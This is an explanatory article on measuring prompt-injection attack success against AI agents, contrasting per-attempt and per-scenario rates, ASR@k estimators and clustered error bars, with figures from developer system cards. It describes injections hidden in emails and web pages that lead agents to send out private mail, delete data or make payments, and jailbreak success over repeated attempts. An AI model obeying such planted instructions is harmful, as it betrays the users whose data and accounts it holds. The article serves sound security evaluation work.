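# Per-Attempt and Per-Scenario Attack Success Rates in Red-Teaming of AI Agents

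## What counts as an attempt, a scenario and a successful attack

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser, a code terminal or an email account. A person gives it a task, and the agent works through it step by step, reading whatever it needs. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, through web pages, shared documents and incoming mail. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides a malicious instruction in this material, hoping that the agent will follow it as though it came from the user.

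Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, the test report published with the model in May 2026, gives a simple example of an injection. A user asks an agent to summarise an email, and hidden text in the email tells the agent to send all recent internal communications to the attacker. The attacker does not need to know in advance who will read the text, because an instruction planted on a public page can reach every agent that opens it. Anthropic considers the danger greatest where an agent can both see private data and act on the user's behalf.

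In red-teaming, developers or outsiders working with them attack an AI agent in a test environment and count how often they succeed. The per-attempt success rate is the share of all attacks that worked, and the per-scenario rate is the share of test set-ups in which at least one attack worked. Both rates come from the same runs, but one can be many times the other, and they can rank two models in opposite order.

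### How a test runs

A scenario consists of a user task, an environment, a place for the injection and a harmful goal. In the email example, the task is the summary, the environment is a mock mailbox, the injection is in the body of a message, and the goal is to make the agent send out internal mail. In other published scenarios, the goal is to delete data or make payments the user never wanted. Some sources use "environment" or "test case" instead of "scenario".

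An attempt is one run of the agent on the user's task with one injection in place. After each attempt, the tester resets the environment and starts another, until the attempt budget (the number of attempts allowed in each scenario) runs out. Testers repeat attempts because language models vary from run to run, so an injection that failed once may succeed the next time, and because the attacker may change the wording between runs. Runs that repeat the same wording and runs that change it both count as attempts, although they test somewhat different things.

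In its browser tests for Opus 4.8, Anthropic used a program inside the test environment to decide whether each attack had succeeded. For the email example, such a program might look for an outgoing message to the attacker's address. The result then depends on what the agent did, regardless of what it wrote about the suspicious text. A second language model can also read the record of the run and judge whether the attack succeeded. Anthropic used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, this way in its browser tests of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, and warned that the grader might count some failed attacks as successes while missing almost no real ones. The success rates from that test are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

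An agent that takes another route through a website and never opens the poisoned page has not resisted the injection, so Anthropic counted only injections that the model had viewed. This rule probably explains why one of the per-scenario figures for the older Claude Opus 4.7 is 74.2%, which is possible with 128 scenarios (95 of 128) but not with all 129. For the next model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic avoided the problem by choosing environments in which the agent always sees the attack.

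### Two rates from one grid

Suppose a tester has three scenarios and an attempt budget of four.

| Scenario | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | success | success | 4 of 4 |
| B | failure | failure | failure | failure | 0 of 4 |
| C | failure | failure | failure | success | 1 of 4 |

The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts across all scenarios. Here that is 5/12, or 41.7%. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Scenarios A and C each have at least one success, so the rate is 2/3, or 66.7%.

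The per-attempt rate is the probability that the attack worked in a run picked at random from this test. The per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once in four tries. Scenario C's single success adds only one in twelve to the per-attempt rate, but it raises the per-scenario rate as much as scenario A's four successes do.

On the same grid, exactly one attempt in each scenario might succeed against a second agent. Its per-attempt rate would be 3/12, or 25%, which is lower than the first agent's, but its per-scenario rate would be 100%, which is higher. Which agent is safer depends on what the attacker can do, especially whether they can try again.

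For the same reason, a per-scenario rate can't be interpreted without its attempt budget. If the tester had stopped after three attempts, scenario C would have counted as unbroken and the per-scenario rate would have been 1/3. With one attempt per scenario, the two rates would have been identical. A hundred more attempts might have broken scenario B. As attempts accumulate in a given set of runs, the per-scenario rate can only stay level or rise, because a broken scenario still counts as broken if later attempts fail. The per-attempt rate can rise or fall because it is an average.

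The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker's chance of success against Opus 4.5 was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. "Attack success rate" could describe any of these figures, so readers need the number of attempts to interpret one.

### Attackers, surfaces and settings

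The rates also depend on the attacker. An adaptive attacker, human or automated, changes its injections in response to what the target does. A fixed attack set is a collection of injections that testers replay unchanged against each model. Fixed sets take little effort to run and make models easy to compare, but Anthropic warns that they can give false comfort, since a model may withstand the known attacks and fail against new ones. The choice of adaptive attacker also matters. Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, could not at first break Anthropic's latest models in coding tests. Anthropic and Gray Swan then trained a stronger version against older models, and that version succeeded. Anthropic told readers not to compare the new coding figures with those in earlier cards.

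A surface is the kind of access through which an attack reaches the agent. Common surfaces are coding, computer use (where the agent operates a graphical interface), the browser, and other tools. Thinking is a setting in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers or acts. Developers often test with it on and off.

Safeguards are protections outside the model. Anthropic runs probes in many of its products to inspect tool results and flag likely injections before the model acts on them. Some products also offer auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. A rate "without safeguards" is for the model alone, but a customer using one of these products would normally have at least the probes in place.

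### The 31.5% headline

The browser test of Claude Opus 4.8 shows how different a result can look when only one of the two rates is reported. Anthropic used 129 web environments that it had kept out of the models' training, with attacks from professional red-teamers and ten attempts per environment. With thinking on and safeguards off, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, or roughly 406 of 1,290. The same table gave a per-scenario rate of 62.8%. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported the per-scenario result as a count, 81 of 129 scenarios.

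Press coverage used the first number. VentureBeat, a technology news site, opened its account by saying that an attacker hijacked the model "31.5% of the time". On 1 June, Miller (2026) told investors in *Understanding the Implications of AI Browser Agent Hijacking Rates* that nearly one in three attempts had succeeded. Miller specified the unit, but VentureBeat did not, so a reader could easily think that about a third of the test situations ended in a hijack, when nearly two thirds of them did at some point within ten tries.

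The VentureBeat article later explains both rates correctly and calls the per-scenario rate "the harder cut". But its table comparing four developers, the part a security team is most likely to copy into a risk review, gives only one headline rate without safeguards, 31.5%.

The red-teamers developed their attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then transferred those attacks to the other models. The article is therefore also wrong to say that the attacker adapted in real time when testing Opus 4.8. That test was closer to a fixed attack set, and Anthropic says the test may have missed weaknesses specific to the newer model. Both the 31.5% and the 62.8% could have been higher if red-teamers had attacked Opus 4.8 directly.

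### How both rates came into print

In VentureBeat's comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, only Anthropic showed how attack success grows with repeated attempts. The historical record of paired per-attempt and per-scenario figures therefore comes mostly from Anthropic's system cards.

The Anthropic system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts, often written ASR@k. It had no per-scenario column. For tool use, k was 1, 10 and 100, and for coding and computer use it was 1 and 200. The browser tests allowed 100 attempts per environment, but Anthropic printed only a single rate for them, the share of encountered attacks that worked. In a post on its browser extension, Anthropic put this rate at 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without extra safeguards. That figure doesn't show whether the successes were spread over most of the environments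 or concentrated in a few.

Both rates for browser use had been published together by February 2026, before the Opus 4.8 card. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 389 browser scenarios, with ten different injections in each. With thinking on and no safeguards, 0.29% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 2.06% of scenarios. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates of 20.45% and 54.24% in the same test. Results for coding and computer use kept the older format, which gives success rates at 1 and 200 attempts. VentureBeat reported both computer-use rates at the time, 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, so its readers had a fuller picture of Opus 4.6 than the later headline gave them of Opus 4.8.

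The May card for Opus 4.8 kept this mixed arrangement. In the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic used the column headings "Attempts" and "Scenarios" for all three surfaces and defined the two rates in a sentence beneath each table. It also reprinted the Opus 4.8 coding results under the new headings, with the same numbers. With thinking on and safeguards off, the attack success rates for Opus 4.8 were listed in May as 7.03% at "1 attempt" and 57.5% at "200 attempts", and in July as 7.03% of attempts and 23 of 40 scenarios, which is 57.5%.

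The older format already included both rates, at least for these tests. The 7.03% figure can't come from a single attempt in each of the 40 scenarios, because that would give a multiple of 2.5%. It is the average over all 8,000 attempts, of which about 562 succeeded. The old label was a little misleading, since Anthropic described the attacker as refining its attack over the 200 attempts. The average therefore mixes early tries with later and possibly better ones, and may not equal the chance that the first try succeeds.

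## The arithmetic that links the two rates

Suppose a test has m scenarios, with n attempts in each. Let T be the number of successful attempts and b the number of broken scenarios, meaning those in which at least one attempt succeeded. The per-attempt rate A is T/(mn), and the per-scenario rate S is b/m.

The repeat rate C connects the two. It is the average share of attempts that succeed within broken scenarios. All T successes lie in the b broken scenarios, and those scenarios had bn attempts between them, so C = T/(bn). Multiplying S by C cancels b and leaves T/(mn), which is the per-attempt rate:

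A = S × C

In the three-scenario grid of the previous section, the repeat rate is the average of 100% and 25%, or 62.5%. Multiplying the per-scenario rate of 66.7% by 62.5% gives the per-attempt rate of 41.7%.

A low per-attempt rate can therefore mean that few scenarios have a weakness, or that many do but the attacker rarely exploits it. Dividing A by S shows which. For the Opus 4.8 browser test, 31.5% divided by 62.8% is about 50%, so in environments where at least one attack succeeded, about five attempts in ten succeeded on average.

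The identity A = S × C requires the same number of attempts in every scenario. If one scenario gets two attempts, both successful, and another gets eight, all failures, then A is 2/10, or 20%, but S × C is 50% × 100%, or 50%. The formula works for unequal numbers of attempts if S is replaced with the share of all attempts that fell in broken scenarios, which here is 20%. Anthropic counts only the injections that the model viewed, which can make the number of attempts slightly unequal across scenarios, so a repeat rate calculated from its browser tables is approximate.

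### How far apart the rates can be

Every broken scenario has at least one success and at most n, so C lies between 1/n and 1. Putting those limits into the identity gives

A ≤ S ≤ min(1, nA)

S equals A when every broken scenario breaks on every attempt, and reaches nA when each breaks exactly once. The ratio of S to A is 1/C, which cannot exceed n, the number of attempts per scenario. With ten attempts, the per-scenario rate can be up to ten times the per-attempt rate, and with 200 attempts, up to 200 times.

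The upper bound is most useful when A is small. With ten attempts and a per-attempt rate of 0.29%, as in the Opus 4.6 browser test, the per-scenario rate can be at most 2.9%, however the successes were distributed across scenarios (Anthropic reported 2.06%). If the per-attempt rate is 31.5% instead, nA is well over 100%, so that rate alone shows only that S is between 31.5% and 100%.

The bounds also provide a quick check on a published table. If S falls outside them, the budgets were unequal, the two rates came from different runs, or someone made a mistake.

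### How two settings can swap places

Suppose a tester runs ten scenarios with ten attempts each, under two settings of the same agent.

| Setting | Broken scenarios | Successes in each broken scenario | A | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 18% | 20% | 90% |
| Y | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8% | 80% | 10% |

X is more than twice as vulnerable as Y by the per-attempt rate, but Y is four times as vulnerable as X by the per-scenario rate. Both results are correct. X has two severe weaknesses that an attacker can exploit on almost every attempt, and a developer could probably find and fix them. Y has a weakness in nearly every scenario, but an attacker needs many attempts to exploit it.

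A reversal like this happens whenever the repeat rates differ by a larger factor than the per-scenario rates, and in the opposite direction. Here X's repeat rate is nine times Y's, while Y's per-scenario rate is four times X's, so X has the higher per-attempt rate.

### Why pooling the attempts overstates the per-scenario rate

The counts so far describe only the runs that took place, so predicting the result for a different budget requires a probability model. The simplest one gives each scenario i its own success probability p_i and treats the attempts in that scenario as independent. Under this model, A estimates the mean of the p_i. All k attempts in scenario i fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. The per-scenario rate at k attempts estimates the mean of that probability over the scenarios.

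Putting A straight into the formula, as 1 − (1 − A)^k, instead of working scenario by scenario can overestimate the per-scenario rate. For the Opus 4.8 browser test, it predicts that ten attempts would break 97.7% of environments, but the measured figure was 62.8%.

The shortcut fails because of Jensen's inequality. For a concave function, whose slope never increases, the average of the values is at most the value at the average. The function 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave because its second derivative, −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k − 2), is never positive between 0 and 1. The mean of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k is therefore at most 1 − (1 − A)^k, where A here is the true mean chance. For two or more attempts, the two sides are equal only if every scenario has the same chance.

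The same mean per-attempt success rate can produce different per-scenario rates, depending on how success is distributed across scenarios. Suppose each attempt has a 0% chance of success in one scenario and a 20% chance in another, for a mean of 10%. Ten attempts at each never break the first scenario and break the second with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 89.3%, so the expected per-scenario rate is 44.6%. If the chance were 10% in both scenarios, the expected rate would be 1 − 0.9^10, or 65.1%. The uneven case has a lower rate because repeated successes in the same scenario count only once.

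Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect with real models in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They gave 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, an open chat model from Meta, and sampled 49 answers per request under each of 49 settings that varied the randomness of word choice. The chance that a single answer complied stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one compliant answer in 49 rose as randomness increased. At the more random settings, many requests were less likely to succeed on one try, but others went from practically no chance to a small one, which 49 tries are enough to turn into a likely success.

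Setting Y seems to contradict the inequality, because its per-scenario rate is 80%, while the pooled formula predicts 56.6% from its per-attempt rate of 8%. This may be luck, because Jensen's inequality is about long-run averages and a single test can come out above them. If eight successes fell at random among Y's 100 attempts, they would land in eight different scenarios about 2.4% of the time.

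Another possible reason is that the attempts within a scenario weren't alike. Suppose the tester uses the same number of injections in every scenario, ten, and one always works while the other nine never do. The average chance of success per attempt is 10%, so the pooled formula predicts that ten attempts will break 65.1% of scenarios, but they actually break 100%. Differences between the injections within a scenario therefore raise S above the pooled prediction, while differences between scenarios lower it. S was far below the pooled prediction in the Opus 4.8 test, so the differences between scenarios must have had a much larger effect there.

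### How a spread of chances flattens the curve

A beta distribution is a standard way to describe how a chance varies between 0 and 1 from one scenario to another. Its parameters are α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). With α = 1 and β = 9, the mean is 10% and the density at chance p is 9(1 − p)^8. About 61% of scenarios then have a chance below 10%, and a minority have a much higher one.

The share of scenarios in which all k attempts fail is the average of (1 − p)^k over this distribution. This is the integral of 9(1 − p)^(8 + k) from 0 to 1, which equals 9/(9 + k). The share with at least one success in k attempts is therefore k/(9 + k). For one attempt this is 1/10, which matches the mean per-attempt rate. It rises to 10/19, or 52.6%, for ten attempts and 100/109, or 91.7%, for a hundred.

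*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the general form for other values of α and β, 1 − Γ(α + β)Γ(β + k)/(Γ(β)Γ(α + β + k)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. The last row of the table below uses this formula for a more extreme spread, in which about 62% of scenarios have a chance below 1% and about 8% have a chance above 50%.

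| How the chances vary | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario at 10% | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Beta, α = 1, β = 9 | 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| Beta, α = 0.1, β = 0.9 | 10% | 26.0% | 41.0% | 53.1% |

All three rows have the same per-attempt rate. They differ after the first attempt because the easy scenarios break early and leave the hard ones behind. In the middle row, scenarios that have survived j attempts have an average chance of 1/(10 + j) of breaking on the next one. This average starts at 10%, drops to 5% after ten failures and reaches 1% after 90, even though each scenario's own chance stays the same.

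Schaeffer and colleagues set out to explain a puzzling result from an earlier study of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with a harmful request. That study made up to 10,000 attempts per request and found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power law, a × k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants for each model. When the success rate is close to 100%, its negative logarithm is almost the same as the share of requests still unbroken. But if a single request has a fixed chance of success on each attempt, the probability that every attempt fails falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues reexamined the data for 159 requests and confirmed that the decline was exponential for each individual request.

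They showed that many exponentials decaying at different speeds can add up to a power law. At large k, only requests with tiny success chances remain unbroken, so the shape of the average depends on how many such requests there are. They proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of chances near zero behaves like p^(b − 1) and, under mild conditions, only then. For a beta distribution, the exponent is α. In the middle row of the table, doubling a large number of attempts therefore roughly halves the unbroken share. In the last row, halving that share takes about 1,024 (2^10) times as many attempts.

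The fitted exponents for text jailbreaks ranged from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o mini. At those values, halving the negative logarithm takes about 15 times as many attempts for Gemini 1.5 Pro and about four times as many for GPT-4o mini. One small model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. The attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the curve.

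These results are for chat models from 2024, and the curve for hijacked agents could have a different shape. An ordinary beta distribution fits such data badly because the highest chance of success on a single attempt was often only 1% or 10%, so Schaeffer and colleagues needed an extra parameter to set that ceiling. They suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark builders choose items with a spread of difficulty. If so, the slope depends on how testers picked the scenarios as well as on the model.

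Testing a scenario with only a few attempts reveals little about the success rate over many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, so a ten-attempt test can hardly distinguish this scenario from one that is impossible to break. A thousand attempts would make the difference obvious.

### Estimating success within k attempts

For any k up to the number of attempts actually made, a tester can estimate the curve without assuming a distribution. If a scenario had c successes in n attempts, the estimate of success within k is

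1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all failures. Averaging the result over scenarios gives ASR@k for the whole test. Schaeffer and colleagues credit this estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code, and note that it is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.

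When k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n, and its average over scenarios is A. When k = n, it gives 1 for a broken scenario and 0 for an unbroken one, so its average is S. A and S are the endpoints of a single curve over k, and a developer who kept the count for each scenario could publish the whole curve.

For settings X and Y, the curves cross early:

| Setting | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
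|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 18% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Y | 8% | 16% | 24% | 40% | 80% |

X is more vulnerable than Y to an attacker who gets one or two attempts, but less vulnerable to one who gets three or more. X's curve stops rising after two attempts because each of its broken scenarios had only one failed attack, so any two attempts at one of them include a success.

The more obvious estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, uses the observed share of successes c/n as the success probability and is biased low. For a scenario with one success in ten attempts, it gives a 41.0% chance of at least one success within five attempts, while the unbiased estimator gives 50%. The bias arises because c/n is noisy, and averaging a concave function over noisy inputs gives too low a result. Pooling different scenarios causes an error in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two errors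 to cancel.

The estimator is undefined when k is greater than n, so any claim about 1,000 attempts based on a test of ten requires assuming a distribution, such as the beta.

A similar-looking measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k trials succeed, estimated as choose(c, k)/choose(n, k). In one of X's broken scenarios, where nine of ten attempts worked, an attacker with two tries is certain to succeed at least once and has an 80% chance of succeeding both times. In one of Y's broken scenarios, those probabilities are 20% and zero.

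Sources differ on whether they count the attacker's successes or the agent's. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026), a security benchmark in which an agent and a simulated user both act on the same environment, counts a run as a success when the agent stays safe. Its pass^k is the chance that the agent stays safe k times in a row, so 1 − pass^k is the chance of at least one breach in k runs, which is the same quantity as ASR@k.

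Aleksandrov and colleagues report a pass^k of 72.2% for one run and 59.6% for five, averaged over tasks and several models. The chance of at least one breach therefore rises from 27.8% to 40.4%. If every run on every task carried the same 27.8% risk, five runs would produce at least one breach 80.4% of the time. The observed figure is lower because the agents failed repeatedly on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Part of that concentration comes from the test design, since the agents ran with deterministic settings and only the simulated user introduced variation between runs.

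### When one attempt affects the next

The equation A = S × C and the bounds hold regardless of how the attempts were made, because they depend only on counts of outcomes. The probability model and the estimators for k attempts also assume that the order of attempts doesn't matter, which is false for an adaptive attacker.

Suppose an attacker fails five times in a scenario, learns from the failures, and then succeeds five times. The estimator gives a 50% chance of success on a single attempt, based on five successes in ten. It gives a chance of 1 − 1/252, or 99.6%, for success within five attempts, even though the attacker's first five attempts all failed.

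The remedy is to keep the attempts in order and report the share of scenarios broken by the first attempt, by the tenth, and so on. Each scenario then counts as one complete campaign, and the per-scenario rate at the full budget is the share of campaigns that succeeded. To measure how much a campaign's outcome varies by chance, the tester has to rerun the attacker from scratch. If the attacker reuses a successful injection from one scenario in the next, the scenarios aren't independent either, and the result may depend on their order.

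Stopping at the first success saves money and leaves the per-scenario rate unchanged, but it can distort the per-attempt rate because it removes attempts only from scenarios where the attack works. If an attack always succeeds in one scenario and never succeeds in another, running all ten budgeted attempts in each gives a per-attempt rate of 10/20, or 50%. Stopping at the first success gives one success in 11 attempts, or 9.1%.

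Averaging each scenario's success rate doesn't solve this in general. An attack that works half the time will often work on the first try, and the tester would then record 100% for that scenario. Over many such scenarios, the average would be about 69% instead of 50%. The repeat rate can't be measured either, since no scenario can have more than one success.

The jailbreak data that Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed came from a study that stopped in this way, after the first success or 10,000 attempts, and drew its samples in batches of 60. They acknowledge in an appendix that calling these attempts independent was "not fully correct". They suggest using a beta-negative-binomial distribution instead, which describes the number of failures before a success, with a further adjustment for the cap. Their theorems don't depend on the sampling, but they suspect the sampling explains why two ways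 of estimating the exponent agreed less well for jailbreaks than for a set of maths problems that each got the full 10,000 attempts.

### How precise each rate is

The standard error of a rate is the typical size of its error due to chance. It is easy to calculate for the per-scenario rate because each scenario has a single yes-or-no result. The formula is √(S(1 − S)/m), which gives 12.6 percentage points for both X and Y.

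The matching formula for the per-attempt rate, √(A(1 − A)/(mn)), is wrong for this kind of test because it treats X's 100 attempts as independent. It gives a standard error of 3.8 points, but all of X's successes came from two scenarios. Another ten scenarios of the same kind might have included zero or four such weak spots.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic paper on the statistics of model tests, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger population of possible questions. Where questions come in related groups, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds to the ordinary variance a term for how far the scores within each group move together:

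SE² = SE₀² + (1/N²) × the sum of (s − A)(s′ − A) over all ordered pairs of different scores s and s′ in the same group

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, N is the total number of scores, and A is their mean. In a red-teaming test, the groups are the scenarios, and each score is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure. If the outcomes of attempts within a scenario are uncorrelated, the extra term is close to zero. If attempts within a scenario always have the same outcome, each scenario counts as a single observation.

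When every scenario gets the same number of runs, the standard error has a simpler formula: the standard deviation of the scenarios' success rates divided by √m. X has two scenarios at 90% and eight at zero, which gives a standard error of 12.0 points, about three times the naive figure. Its 100 attempts therefore give about as much precision as ten independent ones. For Y, whose successes were spread evenly across scenarios, the same calculation gives 1.3 points.

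The per-attempt rates of X and Y differ by 10 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 12, so the per-attempt ranking could easily be due to which scenarios the tester chose. The per-scenario rates differ by 60 points with a standard error of about 18, so the per-scenario ranking is clearly better supported, although these formulas are rough with only ten scenarios. If both settings ran on the same scenarios, the tester can compare them more precisely by subtracting the results scenario by scenario and calculating the standard error from those differences. By Miller's formula, this halves the variance of the estimated difference if the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

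One of Miller's examples shows why ten attempts in one scenario are worth fewer than ten independent ones. Suppose success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which correspond to scenarios here. A third of the variance of a single result then comes from which question the tester picked, and two thirds from run-to-run luck. Running each question ten times cuts the variance from luck to a tenth but doesn't change the variance from question choice, so the total falls to 40% of what it was. Ten times as many questions would cut it to 10%. Ten attempts at one question are therefore worth 2.5 independent attempts, and no number of repeats could be worth more than three. Unless the purpose is to learn what a persistent attacker can do, money for a 50th attempt in a scenario would usually add more precision if spent on a new scenario.

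Miller also measured the effect on real tests of Anthropic models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on a reading test with several questions per passage, but only 1.10 times on another. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, cites the threefold figure as the effect of sampling the same item repeatedly. But that figure came from different questions about a shared passage, so it doesn't measure the effect of repeated attacks on one scenario. The X example shows that this effect can be just as large.

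Naive standard errors appear to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the correct values would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. The paper resamples whole questions instead of single answers, and a red-teaming analyst could resample whole scenarios in the same way.

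Clustering doesn't always overturn a result. Aleksandrov and colleagues compared 1,960 runs without an active user against 1,960 runs with one, and the attack success rate rose from 26.9% to 41.1%. They used Fisher's exact test and Wilson intervals, which in their usual form treat all runs as independent, although each model ran each task five times. Even if those five runs were identical, the standard error would grow only by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and the difference would still be more than four standard errors. The models also shared the same small set of tasks, and allowing for that would widen the uncertainty further.

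All of this applies when the goal is to generalise beyond the tested scenarios. If the ten scenarios were the only ones that mattered, say because they covered everything a narrow product does, X's standard error would reflect only random variation between runs and would fall to about 1.3 points.

When no attack succeeds, these formulas give a standard error of zero, which would mean perfect certainty. A better approach is to find the largest success chance that is still reasonably compatible with the result. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound at 95% confidence of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A single scenario that survives ten attempts could still have a success chance of 26%. (The shortcut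 gives 30%, which is a little high for such a small n.)

For a whole test, n should be the number of scenarios. Suppose 100 scenarios with ten attempts each produce no successes. Dividing 3 by 100 gives an upper bound of about 3% on the per-scenario rate at ten attempts. The per-attempt rate can't exceed the per-scenario rate, so 3% is a safe bound on it too, however similar the attempts within a scenario are. Dividing 3 by all 1,000 attempts would give a per-attempt bound of 0.3%, but that treats the ten attempts in each scenario as independent tests. The 3% bounds apply only to the attacker who ran the test and to scenarios drawn from the same source.

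## Developer tests without safeguards: models and thinking settings compared

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports per-attempt and per-scenario attack success rates for four models on three surfaces. Anthropic ran each test with safeguards (probes or auto mode) and again without them. The runs without safeguards show how the models themselves compare and whether thinking makes an agent harder to hijack.

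### The three tests

| Surface | Scenarios | Attempts in each | Total attempts | Source of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 8,000 | Shade, trained on these scenarios against older models |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 2,800 | Shade, optimised on these scenarios |
| Browser | 129 | 10 | 1,290 | Professional red-teamers working against Opus 4.7 |

Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool, combines search, human suggestions and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Gray Swan then ran the trained attacker unchanged against newer models on the same 40 scenarios, though the attacker could still vary its injections over the 200 attempts.

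This design can bias the results in two directions. Training on the test scenarios probably raises the success rates, since a real attacker could rarely practice on the exact set-up. Training against older models probably lowers the rates for newer ones, because an attack that exploits a quirk of Opus 4.6 may fail on a model without that quirk. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic warns that the coding rate for Sonnet 4.6 isn't directly comparable with the others, since the attacker had trained against that model. An unknown part of any improvement from Sonnet 4.6 to a later model therefore reflects the attacker's training.

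In the browser test with thinking on, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against the older Sonnet 4.6 and 40.0% against Opus 4.7, the original target. Some attacks evidently transfer well between models, so a low rate on a newer model doesn't necessarily mean that the attacks transferred poorly.

A program checked the results of the browser test, but Anthropic doesn't say who or what judged success in the coding and computer-use tests. Anthropic originally described all three tests as adaptive. In September it dropped that description for the browser test only, which fits how the browser attacks were made.

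The cards from May to September do not make clear whether the ten browser attempts in a scenario repeat one injection or use ten different ones. Anthropic's February test of Opus 4.6 used ten different injections per scenario, but for the 129 newer environments Anthropic reports only the number of attempts. In the environments that attackers broke, about half of the attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, which could mean that one injection works half the time or that five of ten injections always work. If the attempts repeat one injection, the per-scenario rate measures how much an attacker gains from chance by retrying the same text. The rate also includes the benefit of trying different text if the injections vary.

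### The July results and a mislabelled setting

Each cell below gives the per-attempt rate, followed by the number of broken scenarios.

| Surface | Model | Thinking on | Reported as thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13/40 | 0.41%, 8/40 (adaptive) |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23/40 | 17.44%, 38/40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7/40 | 0.29%, 6/40 (adaptive) |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8/40 | not reported |
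| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54%, 1/14 | 0.39%, 1/14 (adaptive) |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 7/14 | 6.21%, 9/14 |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25%, 4/14 | 6.04%, 7/14 (adaptive) |
| Computer use | Mythos 5 | 0.82%, 4/14 | not reported |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11/129 | 4.30%, 15/129 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81/129 | 17.8%, 60/129 |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.93%, 9/129 | 1.01%, 7/129 |
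| Browser | Mythos 5 | 29.7%, 71/129 | not reported |

The original card wrongly labels the four cells marked "adaptive" as "without thinking". Anthropic disclosed on 1 September, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that Gray Swan had found an error in its earlier coding and computer-use tests. Runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used adaptive thinking, because the default in Anthropic's API had changed and the testers had not set the option explicitly.

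In adaptive thinking, the model decides how much to reason about each request. When Anthropic introduced the mode with Opus 4.6, it said the model would still reason at length on most queries at the default effort level. The mislabelled cells therefore compare two forms of thinking and contain no results for a model that doesn't think at all. The error did not affect Opus 4.8, which belongs to the previous generation.

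Some browser rows labeled as thinking off may have been run with thinking on. Anthropic ran the July browser test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, and reported results with thinking off. In September it wrote that users and testers can't disable thinking in Claude Cowork, and it published only results with thinking on. It didn't say whether the July browser rows were wrong. The two settings gave very different results for Opus 4.8, so something must have differed between them. The gaps for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were small, and thinking may have been on in both settings.

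### How the models differ

For the browser test with thinking on, the table converts the published rates back into approximate counts. The last column shows the expected number of scenarios broken after ten attempts at each, if every attempt had the same chance of success in every scenario.

| Model | Successful attempts | Broken scenarios | Successes per broken scenario | Expected with equal chances |
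|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 406 | 81 | 5.0 | 126 |
| Mythos 5 | 383 | 71 | 5.4 | 125 |
| Opus 5 | 48 | 11 | 4.3 | 41 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 9 | 1.3 | 12 |

(The count for Opus 5 is less certain than the others. No whole number of successes out of 1,290 rounds to 3.70%, so a few attempts were probably missing from the calculation.)

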